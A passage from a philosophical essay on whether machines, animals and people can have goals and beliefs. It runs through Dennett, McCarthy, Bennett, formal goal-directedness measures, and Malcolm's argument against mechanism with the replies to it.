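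Cummins also imagines a program with an explicit instruction to bring the queen out early. The programmer believes this is a good idea, but Cummins denies that the program does. It carries out the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. For him, a belief requires a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and assess against evidence. The program's record of where the pieces stand comes close to meeting this standard, but the instruction about the queen does not.

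This distinction affects behaviour. A human player who thought she should get her queen out early would probably change her mind after losing it in twenty games, or if a stronger player explained the danger. The program will still bring its queen out early in the twenty-first game. So the designer's remark predicts the program's openings well but its response to experience badly. Dennett can accept this, since he holds that failed predictions count against an attribution. But it means that a description can be very useful for a narrow purpose without describing a good case of belief, because ordinary beliefs combine with other beliefs and change in response to evidence.

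### Patterns that are there to find

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, went further than he had in 1971 and argued that the intentional stance picks out something objective. He starts with a picture made of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form black bars, except that some dots are the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. The sender could instead state the rule and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 900 dots, so nine exceptions would take about 90 bits, and the rule would add only a few more. If a random half of the dots were wrong, the rule would save nothing.

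Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The bars would still be there even if creatures with different eyes did not notice them.

Dennett then applies this to a deterministic world. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of squares that are either on or off. A fixed rule determines each square's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. An arrangement of squares can work as a general-purpose computer, so a large enough one could play chess. Calculating its next move from the rule would mean working out a few trillion squares over a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who had worked out which squares stood for which pieces could usually predict the move by looking for a good one. She would win money by betting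 on her predictions, even though the rule determines every move. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, because people have got rich by selling horoscopes but not by betting on them.

This is a better answer to someone who says the chess program's goals are only a manner of speaking. Anyone can check how much shorter a description is and how often its predictions come true. But Dennett does not think there is always one correct description. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. They make mistakes on different occasions, but over the years they predict her behavior equally well. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Dennett argues, Jones may treat this as one of his misses, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster.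 On Dennett's view, there need be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs.

The dots show that two summaries can be equally good overall while disagreeing about particular dots, but it is much harder to accept that Ella's state of mind is like this. If she has been thinking about suicide for weeks, Jones has missed something important about her, and being right about the lobster does not make up for it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are formulae in a language of thought written in the brain, so on his view a good enough look inside Ella would settle the matter. Dennett replies that an orderly pattern in what people do need not come from an equally orderly process in the brain, because selection can produce well-designed behaviour without any rules being written there. Birds' wings, for example, conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing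 a statement of them.

### A thermostat with three beliefs

If being predictable as a rational agent is enough for having beliefs, many things may have them. A paperweight, for example, behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. We can dismiss this desire on the test in *Real Patterns*, because "it will stay put until someone moves it" predicts just as much in as few words, but a thermostat is a harder case.

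In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, says that even machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He wanted to apply mental terms one at a time instead of asking whether a machine had a mind. *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), a programmer's blog, lists the three beliefs in his thermostat example, which are that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that it is OK. The thermostat's only goal is that the room should be OK.

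McCarthy held that attributing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He treated usefulness as a separate question, and thought such attributions were most useful for systems whose structure we know little about. But he also gave reasons for making them when we have a program's complete listing. We may be unable to observe the program's present state, or a simulation may be a billion times too slow. Attributing beliefs may also let us reach general conclusions that no finite number of simulations could establish. It can help with repairs too, since an engineer can often work out that a program has some false belief and then look for the code responsible.

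These are good reasons for using the vocabulary, but, as McCarthy says himself, they all concern the limits of what people can know and calculate. A being with unlimited time and memory would not need to attribute beliefs to the program. McCarthy's account of deliberate action better explains what such talk could be true of. On his view, an output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To say what would have happened, we need a theory in which we can change the intentions and leave everything else alone. He compares this to two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. After watching a film, they can agree that he would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, because they share a theory of skiing. They don't have to describe a whole alternative universe in which he bent them. McCarthy thinks that concepts like deliberate action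 have a definite meaning within such an approximate theory, but may seem to vanish if we try to define them in terms of complete states of the world.

Such a theory is of very little use for a thermostat. Anyone who knows that it turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 20 already knows everything they could learn from its three beliefs. John Searle later dismissed this sort of attribution as mere "as-if" intentionality, but someone who sides with Dennett can also deny that the thermostat has beliefs.

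### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agreed with most of what Dennett said about intentional explanation, but thought Dennett needed a rule for when it was justified. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, proposes that we may explain behaviour by a goal only if the goal covers a class of cases that no single mechanical generalisation covers. If one does cover them, we should prefer it, because its concepts are more basic and apply more widely. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, calls this the unity condition.

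Bennett's example is an animal that seems to be trying to avoid leopards. If it acts this way only when it has just smelled a particular chemical, and always responds with the same muscle movements, then "this smell causes those movements" covers every case, and a desire to escape adds nothing to the explanation. To test whether the desire explains anything more, an observer has to look at cases where there is other evidence of a leopard, such as a growl, or where the usual movements would not lead to safety. If the animal still does something that gets it away from leopards, the smells, sounds and movements may have nothing in common except their connection with leopards, in which case the goal of escaping unifies them.

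The thermostat fails this test, because one kind of temperature change always leads to one kind of switching. A more elaborate heating system might do better if it could light a boiler, close the windows, draw the curtains or order more fuel, and picked whichever of these would warm the room in the circumstances. We could then use "It will get the room warm somehow" to predict behaviour that we could not predict from any single link between a sensor and a switch. Bennett says the condition is a matter of degree and does not depend on whether a thing is an animal or an artefact.

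Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, was not convinced that this settled anything. He replied that what one theorist calls a unifying concept, another will call "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms". A tropism is an automatic response to a stimulus, such as a plant's growth towards light. The sceptic can always replace "it avoids leopards" with a list of responses, such as running from this smell and climbing at that growl. But we can't tell from a list of past cases what the animal will do when it first sees a leopard's reflection in a pool. Dennett accepted that we expect such lists to grow in appropriate ways, and that evolution or learning can justify the expectation.

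The chess program raises a different problem for Bennett. It scores every legal move and plays the best one. That description covers every game it will ever play, so a single mechanical generalisation seems to make the program's goal unnecessary to explain its moves. Bennett could reply that the description is not mechanical in his sense. He allows only descriptions such as "this chemical" or "that muscle", which do not mention what the behaviour is likely to achieve, and no voltage pattern is common to all the positions in which the program can give checkmate. This reply is reasonable, but it shows that the condition depends on which concepts the mechanical description may use. Without some limit on those concepts, every deterministic system would fail the condition, since its complete physical state and the laws of nature cover everything it does.

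### Numbers that sort themselves

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (2024), Taining Zhang, Adam Goldstein and Michael Levin applied psychological vocabulary to something much simpler than a chess program. They rewrote standard procedures for sorting a list of numbers so that each number followed its own local rule for changing places, with no central controller. They also made some numbers faulty, so that those numbers did not follow the procedure. The rewritten procedures handled these faults better than the traditional versions did. Sometimes a list became temporarily less sorted while getting around a faulty number, which the researchers compared to delaying gratification. When they mixed numbers that followed different procedures, numbers with the same procedure tended to cluster together during the sorting, although no instruction called for this.

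A list can become less orderly for a while without any foresight. Take 2, 4, 1, 3, and a rule that swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, working from left to right:

| List | Neighbouring pairs in order | Pairs of any kind out of order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0 |

The first swap is a step backwards if we count only neighbouring pairs that are out of order, but every swap is progress if we count all out-of-order pairs, neighbouring or not. So whether there was a setback depends on how we measure sorting. This small example has no faulty numbers, and it does not explain how sorting worked around them in the larger lists. But it shows that a temporary setback is weak evidence that a system is pursuing a distant goal.

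The clustering is an interesting discovery about the procedures because it surprised people who had known them for decades. But surprise depends on what people had already worked out, so it doesn't show that the numbers have goals. Under Bennett's condition, a goal explains nothing further when a short rule about neighbours covers every swap. Someone defending the attribution of goals would have to find a prediction that is easy to make by treating the list as an agent but hard to make from the rule.

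### An agent or a device

Bennett's contest between two kinds of generalisation can be turned into a calculation. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg describe a device directly by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it acts to achieve. They then use Bayes' rule, a rule for updating the probabilities of competing hypotheses in light of evidence, to calculate from a system's behaviour how likely it is to be an agent or a device.

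Suppose a mouse is in a maze of 16 squares and can move in four directions from each. We start by assuming that the mouse is equally likely to be an agent or a device. We divide the agent's probability equally among 16 possible goals, one for each square, and the device's probability equally among all the tables that fix one direction for each square. The mouse then makes ten moves, each from a different square, by the only shortest route to the cheese. The hypothesis that it is heading for the cheese predicts every move, but started with only a sixteenth of the agent's probability. A table chosen at random has a (1/4)¹⁰ chance of matching all ten moves, or about one in a million. So the odds are 4¹⁰ ÷ 16, or 65,536 to 1, that the mouse is heading for the cheese rather than following a table.

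This partly answers Dennett's remark about tropisms. A list of separate responses can fit anything the mouse does, but each added entry could have been different, which makes any particular list less probable. The single goal is a better explanation because it could easily have been wrong. The answer is only partial because the result depends on the starting probabilities. If we gave a quarter of the device's share to the simple rule "always go north", three moves north would favour the device over an agent whose goal was the square at the northern end, by odds of at least 4 to 1. The paper's subtitle, *A Relative Definition of Agency*, reflects this dependence.

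In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues define a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour points towards a particular goal. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a decision is goal-directed to the extent that one can predict it by assuming it optimises that goal. The score is lowest when the system chooses at random and highest when it always makes the one best choice.

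We can work this out for a mouse that comes to a fork with cheese on one side. Suppose it turns towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Someone who knows nothing about its goals gives each turn a probability of 0.5. The best hypothesis on which it seeks cheese, with occasional mistakes, gives a turn towards the cheese 0.8 and a turn away 0.2. When the mouse turns towards the cheese, the hypothesis gains log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.68 bits. When it turns away, the hypothesis loses about 1.32 bits. The average is

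0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 ≈ 0.28 bits for each turn.

The same calculation for other mice gives:

| Turns towards the cheese | Bits gained per turn |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

*Real Patterns* measures the saving from a good description in the same unit, bits. A mouse that is right 60 per cent of the time scores almost nothing per turn, although over a thousand forks it would clearly not be choosing by chance. The score measures how much the goal helps us predict each turn, and more observations only make us surer of that score.

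### Whether the measurements are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. They think such a measure indicates only how well a formal model fits a system, and they support this with variations on the mouse example.

In one variation there is no cheese, so every route is equally good and random wandering is indistinguishable from the best strategy. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive. But the cheese hypothesis then predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than a coin toss, and the mouse scores 0 whatever it does. They acknowledge this result, but point out that 0 is also the highest score available, so all behaviour is equally directed towards the cheese. That is true only in the sense that none of it is directed towards the cheese.

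The empty maze raises another problem, similar to Scheffler's problem of the cat at the empty mousehole. A mouse may be hunting for cheese that isn't there, and it will still score 0. The natural remedy is to test the mouse in many mazes, some of which contain cheese. Its score then depends on what it would do in other situations, as any sensible account of a goal should allow.

In another variation, a stone replaces the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the stone's behaviour is trivially the best possible, since it cannot do anything else. They accept that the measure may already exclude this case, because a system cannot count as directed towards something it cannot affect. They think a maze with a black hole in place of the cheese is a harder case, because the mouse has real choices but ends up in the hole whichever way it turns. The answer here depends on the goal being tested. If the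 goal is to end up in the hole, all routes are equally good and the score is 0. If the goal is to get there quickly, some routes are better than others, and the mouse's choices are evidence of whether it has that goal. Similarly, we do not conclude that people are trying to die just because everyone eventually does.

Their argument about the exact content of a goal is more serious, and it raises the torpedo's problem of too many goals again. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, only the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. If every piece of cheese in the maze is yellow, "it seeks cheese" and "it seeks yellow things" get the same score. Experiments can rule out some of these goals, as they could for the torpedo, but never all of them. So the measure can only compare goals that someone has thought of, in situations that someone has tested, and cannot completely specify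 what the mouse wants.

They also put two mice in the maze, so each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Modelling both mice quickly becomes too complicated to compute. But this is a limit on what can be computed, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that the absence of a measurement is not evidence that there is nothing to measure. Every molecule in a room has an exact path, for example, even though nobody can compute them all.

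Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether goals can be found by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in a system, but the experiment is too simple to support such a general conclusion. The networks only learned to divide points into two groups, and it isn't clear that a network that does this has a goal at all. The failure may also be due to the kinds of program they used to read the numbers, as they mention. They have better evidence from neuroscience. El-Gaby and colleagues found cells in mice that track progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. This is a problem for Okasha's suggestion that a goal is an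 inner state that represents the end being pursued, but it isn't evidence that the mice lack goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the mouse's score of 0.28 bits depends on the goal under test, the range of mazes and the comparison with random choice, but wrong to conclude that it cannot be objective. A train's speed is relative to the track or to another train, but once we have said which, it is not a matter of opinion. Similarly, two researchers who agree on the goal, the mazes and the comparison should get the same score for the same mouse, although the score does not justify their choice of goal and mazes. Rajcic and Søgaard have some sympathy with the reply that such measures are useful tools even if their assumptions are only rules of thumb, but they would prefer to observe how goal-directed behaviour develops when several agents interact in a simulation. Other researchers have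 meanwhile adapted the behavioural approach to language models by first estimating what a model can do and then assessing how far it uses that ability for a given task.

### Whether an attributed belief can cause anything

An objective pattern may still not amount to a belief. In *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, Puttergill (1997) argues that Dennett reconciles mechanism only with a weaker kind of intentional explanation than the one we rely on when we praise or blame people. In one of his examples, a woman breaks a priceless vase. If she had an epileptic seizure, the breaking was something that happened to her, but if she broke the vase because she could not own it and did not want anyone else to, her reasons produced the movement. Describing the chess program as trying to win may predict its move perfectly, but under Puttergill's distinction it is still an open question whether anything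 like a desire to win produced the move.

Dennett thinks this question has an ordinary answer. Suppose restaurants in New York and Tokyo put up English signs that read "Free Lunch". If the New York sign draws more people, the best explanation is that more of the people who pass it understand it and believe they can eat for free. Changing the sign's colour or lettering would make less difference than changing its meaning. According to Dennett, someone who finds a reliable pattern of this kind has already found a cause, since we can test it by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes. The corresponding experiment with the chess program is to change its goal, for example by making it play to lose, and see whether it still moves the rook to e8.

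The computer would not have made the same move with a different goal, so in this sense the goal does make a difference to the move. But changing the goal means changing the code, and therefore the charges on the transistors, and the original charges were enough by themselves to produce the original move. Malcolm's argument against mechanism starts from the same point about people and their nerves.

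## A man on a ladder and the complete neural explanation

A gust of wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it back. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Norman Malcolm supposes that scientists have a complete neurophysiological theory, which explains and predicts every movement of the human body not caused by an outside force. The theory explains each movement by a neural state and a law of the form "whenever an organism of this structure is in this state, it makes this movement", without any reference to hats or wanting. Malcolm concludes that if such a theory were true, wanting his hat would not be the reason the man climbs, and nobody would ever want anything.

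### The argument in six steps

1. For every bodily movement that no outside force causes, some neural state is sufficient.
2. The laws linking neural states to movements are contingent, which means they could have been false. The principle linking wanting and believing to doing is true because of what the words mean, so it cannot depend on those laws.
3. If a neural state was sufficient for the man's movements, he would have made them even if he had not wanted his hat.
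4. A want causes a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it.
5. So the man's wanting his hat did not cause his movements up the ladder, and the same is true of every other want and movement.
6. Wants that never affect behaviour are not wants. So if the neurophysiology is complete, nobody wants or intends anything.

The principle in step 2 is that a man who wants his hat, and believes he must climb a ladder to get it, will climb unless something interferes. He might be afraid of heights, for example, or suspect that someone will take the ladder away. If nothing interfered and he still stayed on the ground, Malcolm thinks we would have to say that he did not really want his hat. With a neural law, by contrast, it is still conceivable that a man in a given neural state will not raise his arm, however many obstacles we exclude.

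Malcolm took this point from Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised the torpedo paper). In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor wrote that a purposive explanation accounts for an event by the fact that it was needed for some end. He thought that whether animals really behave this way was an empirical question, and argued that the stimulus-response psychology of his time had not shown otherwise. But he agreed that a complete non-purposive explanation would rule purpose out. Long (1979), in *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds*, recounts Taylor's example of a mechanical dog programmed to chase rabbits. For Taylor, the dog's behaviour is not really purposive, because we can explain its movements without the concept of purpose.

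Step 2 is meant to rule out the reply that neural laws provide a deeper version of the same explanation. Malcolm uses hunger to illustrate how one law can be deeper than another. Going without food for long enough always makes people hungry, but suppose it does so only by producing a certain chemical condition in their tissues. The chemical law is more basic because we can use it to work out when the law about fasting would fail. No neural law could play this role for the principle about wanting, because that principle cannot fail. *Malcolm's Argument*, a set of course notes, infers directly from this that the two explanations are incompatible, and extends the conclusion to machines, none of which could then act autonomously. But the point shows only that neural laws do not underlie the principle. Malcolm also needs step 3 to show that a neural explanation excludes a purposive one.

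Malcolm illustrates the rest of the argument with a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden motor, unconnected to the knob, opens the door. The man meant to open the door, but he did not open it. If another motor turned the knob, he did not turn the knob either. He can still say that he moved his hand, but Malcolm thinks we could no longer say so once a neurophysiologist had explained the hand's motion without mentioning his intention. However, the motor takes the action away from the man because it would have opened the door whatever he intended. Nerve signals to the hand are how people ordinarily move their hands, and unless we already accept step 3, we have no reason to think the signals would have been the same without his intention.

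### The exits Malcolm tried to close

Malcolm saw that some theories of mind would allow a mechanist to reject step 3. If the man's intention is a state of his brain, without the intention that state would not have existed and he would not have climbed. Malcolm had two objections to this identity theory. First, he said that it makes no sense to look for an intention's location in the brain. Second, if the theory identifies having the intention with being in the neural state, its defenders must explain how these could be one property rather than two that always occur together, which he thought was hopeless.

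The objection about location is weak, because discoveries can give meaning to a question that had none. In 1800 nobody could have said what it meant to ask where in a cell a family's haemophilia was, but geneticists have since traced it to the X chromosome. The objection about properties is better, and several later replies to Malcolm are attempts to answer it.

Malcolm also rejects epiphenomenalism, the view that brain states cause mental states but mental states cause nothing. On this view too, the man would not have climbed without the intention, because the brain state that causes both would have been missing. But the link between intentions and actions would then be an accident of nature. The brain state that sends people up ladders might always have produced an intention not to climb, and everyone might always have done what they intended not to do. Malcolm rightly calls this absurd.

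He ends by conceding that a complete neural explanation and a complete purposive one might both be true of the same movements. "I do not believe I have really proved this to be impossible," he writes, and he hopes that his paper will provoke a convincing defence of the view that they can.

### Whether he would have climbed anyway

Alvin Goldman replied the following year. He accepted step 4, leaving aside cases in which two separate causes are each sufficient, but denied step 3. Even if a neural state is sufficient for a movement, it does not follow that the want is unnecessary.

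The mistake is easier to see with a kettle. The motion of the molecules in its heating element fully explains why the water boiled, and a physicist could give this explanation without mentioning heat. Yet the water would not have boiled if the element had been cold, because its molecules would have moved differently.

Williamson (1988), in *Mechanism and Rationality*, describes how Goldman applied this to wants. Let W be the man's wanting his hat, N the neural state and M his movement up the ladder. Suppose it is a law of nature that a person has W at a given moment if and only if he has N at that moment. Goldman called such a pair simultaneous nomic equivalents, "nomic" meaning "according to law". N is sufficient for M, as Malcolm says. But as long as the law holds, the man would not have had N without W. If nothing else would have sent him up the ladder, M would not have happened without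 W either, so W is necessary for M even though N is sufficient.

Williamson accepts that W is then necessary in some sense, but denies that this makes it a cause. He imagines a law of nature that all oranges, and only oranges, have five pips, and a disease that only oranges cure. Nothing without five pips could cure the disease, but the orange's chemistry, not its pips, would cure it. In the same way, he argues, a want might always accompany the neural state that moves the man's legs, but not help to cause the movement.

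This is a good objection to treating a correlation as a cause, but it does not rescue step 3. Malcolm claimed that the man would have climbed without the want, and if Goldman's law holds, that is false. The example also depends on a loose connection between pips and chemistry, since we can imagine removing a pip with a needle and finding that the orange still cures the disease. Whether we can imagine removing the want and leaving the brain untouched depends on how closely the two are connected. George Bealer distinguishes the view that the physical facts make the mental facts metaphysically necessary from the view that only laws of nature connect them. If the connection is metaphysically necessary, no man could have exactly this brain and surroundings without wanting his hat.

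David Lewis had already suggested why the connection might be so close. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), he defined experiences by their typical causes and effects, and argued that the brain states with those causes and effects are the experiences. If we extend this to wants, wanting a hat is whatever state typically makes people try to get the hat when they know how. Wants then tend to produce action by definition, but we have to study brains to find out which state does so. A state that always made people climb could not be an intention not to climb, so Malcolm's objection to epiphenomenalism does not apply to this view.

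On this account, step 2 is true but harmless. Poison is a parallel case. By definition, a deadly dose kills unless something prevents it, but chemists had to discover how cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, and nobody thinks this discovery shows that poison never killed anyone.

### Davidson on reasons and causes

Some philosophers who wanted to protect purposive explanation denied that it was causal. A. I. Melden, whom Malcolm quotes, held that causal laws explain bodily movements and are irrelevant to explaining actions. A common argument for this view was that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, but we cannot describe a desire to get a hat without mentioning getting the hat.

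Donald Davidson answered this in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He argued that causes and effects are events, but logical connections hold between descriptions of events. If a spark caused a fire, then "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic, and the spark still caused it. He also thought that only causation could explain the "because" in "he climbed because he wanted his hat". The man may also have wanted to inspect the gutters and known that climbing would let him. If he climbed only for the hat, both reasons justify the climb, but only his desire for the hat explains it. The most natural account of the difference is that only that desire caused him to climb.

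In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson added an account of how mental causes fit into a physical world. He held that mental events cause physical ones, that strict laws cover every cause and its effect, and that there are no strict laws about the mental as such. These claims seem inconsistent, but Davidson reconciled them by proposing that each mental event is also a physical event. A strict law can cover the event under its physical description but not under its mental one. He treated actions similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him the view that an action is something an agent does that is "intentional under some description". If the man frightens a cat by climbing the ladder, he performs one action, which is intentional as climbing but not as frightening the cat.

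If Davidson is right, step 3 is false, because the onset of the man's want was one of the neural events that moved him. Davidson also avoids Malcolm's objection about properties, since he identifies particular events without claiming that wanting a hat is the same property as being in any neural state. But the objection returns in another form. Ernest Sosa gave the example of a loud gunshot that kills someone. The noise is the shot, so the noise killed the victim, but its loudness had nothing to do with the death. Similarly, if the neural event moved the man's legs because of its electrical properties, the fact that it was a desire for a hat may have been just as irrelevant. Williamson concludes that Davidson's theory leads to epiphenomenalism as surely as Goldman's does.

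Davidson himself found that an action can be caused by the right desire and belief without being intentional. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), he imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the fall, and they would have justified letting go, but he does not let go intentionally. Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what counts as "the right way" to cause an action. This leaves his theory incomplete, but it does not help Malcolm, who needs to show that the desire never causes the movement.

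### When a mechanical cause replaces a reason

In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), Dennett attacks the principle that any mechanical explanation of a movement displaces a purposive one. He begins with a case that seems to support it. A man who is otherwise normal never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and a neighbour suspects a bet. A surgeon then finds a small lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, and both have to give up their explanations. Dennett thinks such examples mislead us because they involve a simple mechanical cause and a malfunction.

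He makes a similar point with Dean Wooldridge's example of the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, checks inside and then comes out to drag it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. On one occasion she did this forty times. We would hesitate to say that she goes inside to find out whether the burrow is safe, because such a short routine accounts for everything she does. Dennett argues that this reason for calling the wasp "merely" mechanical would not apply to a man whose behaviour took a physiologist twenty volumes of fine print to explain.

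Williamson doubts that the length of the explanation makes any difference, which is a fair criticism because twenty volumes of physiology could equally describe a seizure. Dennett has a better answer when he discusses what arguments do to people. Spoken arguments move the air, vibrate the eardrum and change the brain, despite the claim that we can argue with reasons but not with causes. Our senses and brains are built to respond to them. If someone creeps up behind a man and shouts "Flinch, please!", the shout makes him flinch by a route that bypasses its meaning, not because he wants to oblige. For Dennett, the important question is whether an input works as information or by a short circuit of this kind.

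This can be tested. If a neighbour calls out that the hat has blown into the hedge, the man comes down the ladder. Nothing anyone tells the man with the lesion will make him say "father". The same test applies to Malcolm's example of a boy running after a ball. Malcolm imagines a technician who explains the boy's movements "without regard to the whereabouts of the ball", using only states of the boy's nervous system. But those states depend on light that reaches the boy's eyes from the ball, and if the ball bounced left, different states would make him run left. If the technician were controlling him through electrodes, he might still run right when the ball bounced left. So even if the same neural processes occurred on one occasion in both cases, the boy would be chasing the ball only in the case without electrodes.

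Alasdair MacIntyre argued in 1957 that no sufficient physical cause can determine rational behaviour, because relevant considerations can always influence it. Dennett replied that every physical system, like the wasp, will fail to respond to some relevant considerations, so people are imperfectly rational, as we already knew. *Tropism and Equivocation* points out that Dennett changed the requirement. MacIntyre required only that some relevant consideration could influence the behaviour, while Dennett discussed whether every such consideration could. By MacIntyre's weaker requirement, the man on the ladder is rational even if his brain is deterministic, since the neighbour's news can change what he does.

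Williamson raises a different objection to Dennett. He accepts that a mechanism can show what he calls designed rationality by behaving sensibly, as the chess computer does. But like Puttergill, he wants more than successful prediction. He thinks intentional action requires a conscious agent who grasps the reasons and acts on them. Even if he is right, the conscious grasp of a reason could itself be a neural process.

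Dennett's test also helps show what justifies a purposive explanation once the twenty volumes are available. Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* lists three possible justifications for explaining an animal's movements by its thoughts and wants. They are that chemistry cannot explain the movements, that we do not know the chemistry, and that the explanation meets his unity condition. A complete neurophysiology would remove the first two but not the third. If the ladder broke, the man might use a rake, lean out of an upstairs window or ask a taller neighbour. These movements involve different muscles, but wanting the hat unifies them.

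### Kim's exclusion argument

Long thinks Malcolm was wrong to treat intentions and neural events as competitors. Two causes compete, he says, only if either could intelligibly have produced the effect. He finds it incoherent that an intention as such, with its meaning, should push on a muscle or a brain cell, so intentions explain what a person does while neural events explain how the limbs move. He also rejects Taylor's reason for denying purposes to the mechanical dog. In his view, the dog lacks experience. If the Earth were the body of a conscious subject, he thinks, a complete physical explanation of an earthquake would not show that the earthquake lacked a purpose.

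But the man can't get the hat unless his limbs move. If his wanting the hat makes no difference to their movement, it is hard to see how it explains his reaching the roof. Jaegwon Kim, in *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989), took up the dispute between Malcolm and Goldman and argued that two complete and independent explanations of one event cannot both stand. In later work he turned this into an argument about causes. Suppose that the man's movement has a sufficient physical cause, N, and that his wanting the hat, W, is not identical with any physical state. An event has two separate sufficient causes only if it is overdetermined, as when two marksmen hit the same victim at the same moment. Actions are not routinely overdetermined, so W does not cause the movement.

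Unlike Malcolm, Kim does not claim that the man would have climbed without W. He can agree with Goldman that without W there would have been no N and no climbing, and still say that N alone caused the climbing. So Goldman's reply does not answer him. Kim's argument does not establish Malcolm's conclusion, however, because we can instead deny that W and N are distinct. Kim thought that we can define beliefs and desires by their causal roles and so identify them with physical states, though he doubted that this would work for the felt quality of experience.

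### Causes that make a difference

Others accept that wants are distinct from neural states but deny that the neural state is always the better candidate for the cause. In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo described a pigeon trained to peck at red things that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet color was enough to make her peck, but she would have pecked at crimson too. Yablo concluded that the triangle's redness is the cause, because a cause should be proportional to its effect, including everything that matters to it and nothing else.

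Christian List and Peter Menzies gave a more exact test in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009). A condition makes a difference to an effect if the effect would occur when the condition holds and would not occur when it fails. To apply the test, we consider the possible situations most like the actual one. Suppose the man's brain could have been in five states at the foot of the ladder:

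| Brain state | Wants his hat | Climbs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N1 (actual) | yes | yes |
| N2 | yes | yes |
| N3 | yes | yes |
| N4 | no | no |
| N5 | no | no |

N2 differs from N1 only in that one nerve cell fires a thousandth of a second later, while N4 and N5 differ from N1 much more. If N1 had not occurred, the man would most likely have been in N2 and still have climbed, so N1 does not make the difference to whether he climbs, even though it was sufficient for climbing. Wanting his hat does make the difference, because he climbs in every nearby situation where he wants it, and if he had not wanted it, he would have been in N4 or N5 and stayed on the ground.

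Which cause makes the difference depends on what we are trying to explain. Malcolm said that the man would have moved in "exactly this way" without his intention. If the effect is the exact movement of every muscle fibre, then N1 may make the difference, because N2 would have moved some fibre slightly later. It also depends on the circumstances. If a surgeon had fitted a device that paralysed the man's legs in every state except N1, the man would not have climbed in N2, so N1 would make the difference to his climbing. List and Menzies accept this and conclude that whether a neural cause excludes a mental one varies from case to case.

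"Being in N1, N2 or N3" is also a physical condition, and it passes the test as well as the want does, but this does not make the want irrelevant. If wanting the hat is just being in one of these states, the two conditions are the same. If wanting involves more than that, the test still gives no reason to prefer one condition to the other.

Kim's more basic objection was that a cause has to produce its effect, and an effect can depend on something that didn't produce it. A plant may die because a gardener did not water it, although her not watering it transferred no energy to the plant. Someone who follows Kim would say that the drying of its cells killed it. But people accept explanations like the one about the gardener all the time, and "he climbed because he wanted his hat" seems to be of that kind. Malcolm can't easily insist on production, since step 4 of his argument uses a test of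 dependence. By that test, the man's wanting his hat is still a cause of his climbing, even if there is a complete neural explanation.

### Steward on animals and an open future

Helen Steward's reason for thinking that some mechanisms cannot act differs from Malcolm's. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that the future is not open if determinism is true, and that it is open if any animals move themselves. Since some animals clearly do move themselves, she concludes that determinism is false. She calls her view agency incompatibilism because it holds that determinism is incompatible with acting at all, not only with acting freely or being morally responsible.

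On Steward's account, to act is to settle something. When a cat stalks a bird, it settles whether a paw moves now and where it lands. If the state of the world before the cat was born fixed each step, the cat would have nothing left to settle. The stalking would be a series of events in the cat's body rather than something the cat did.

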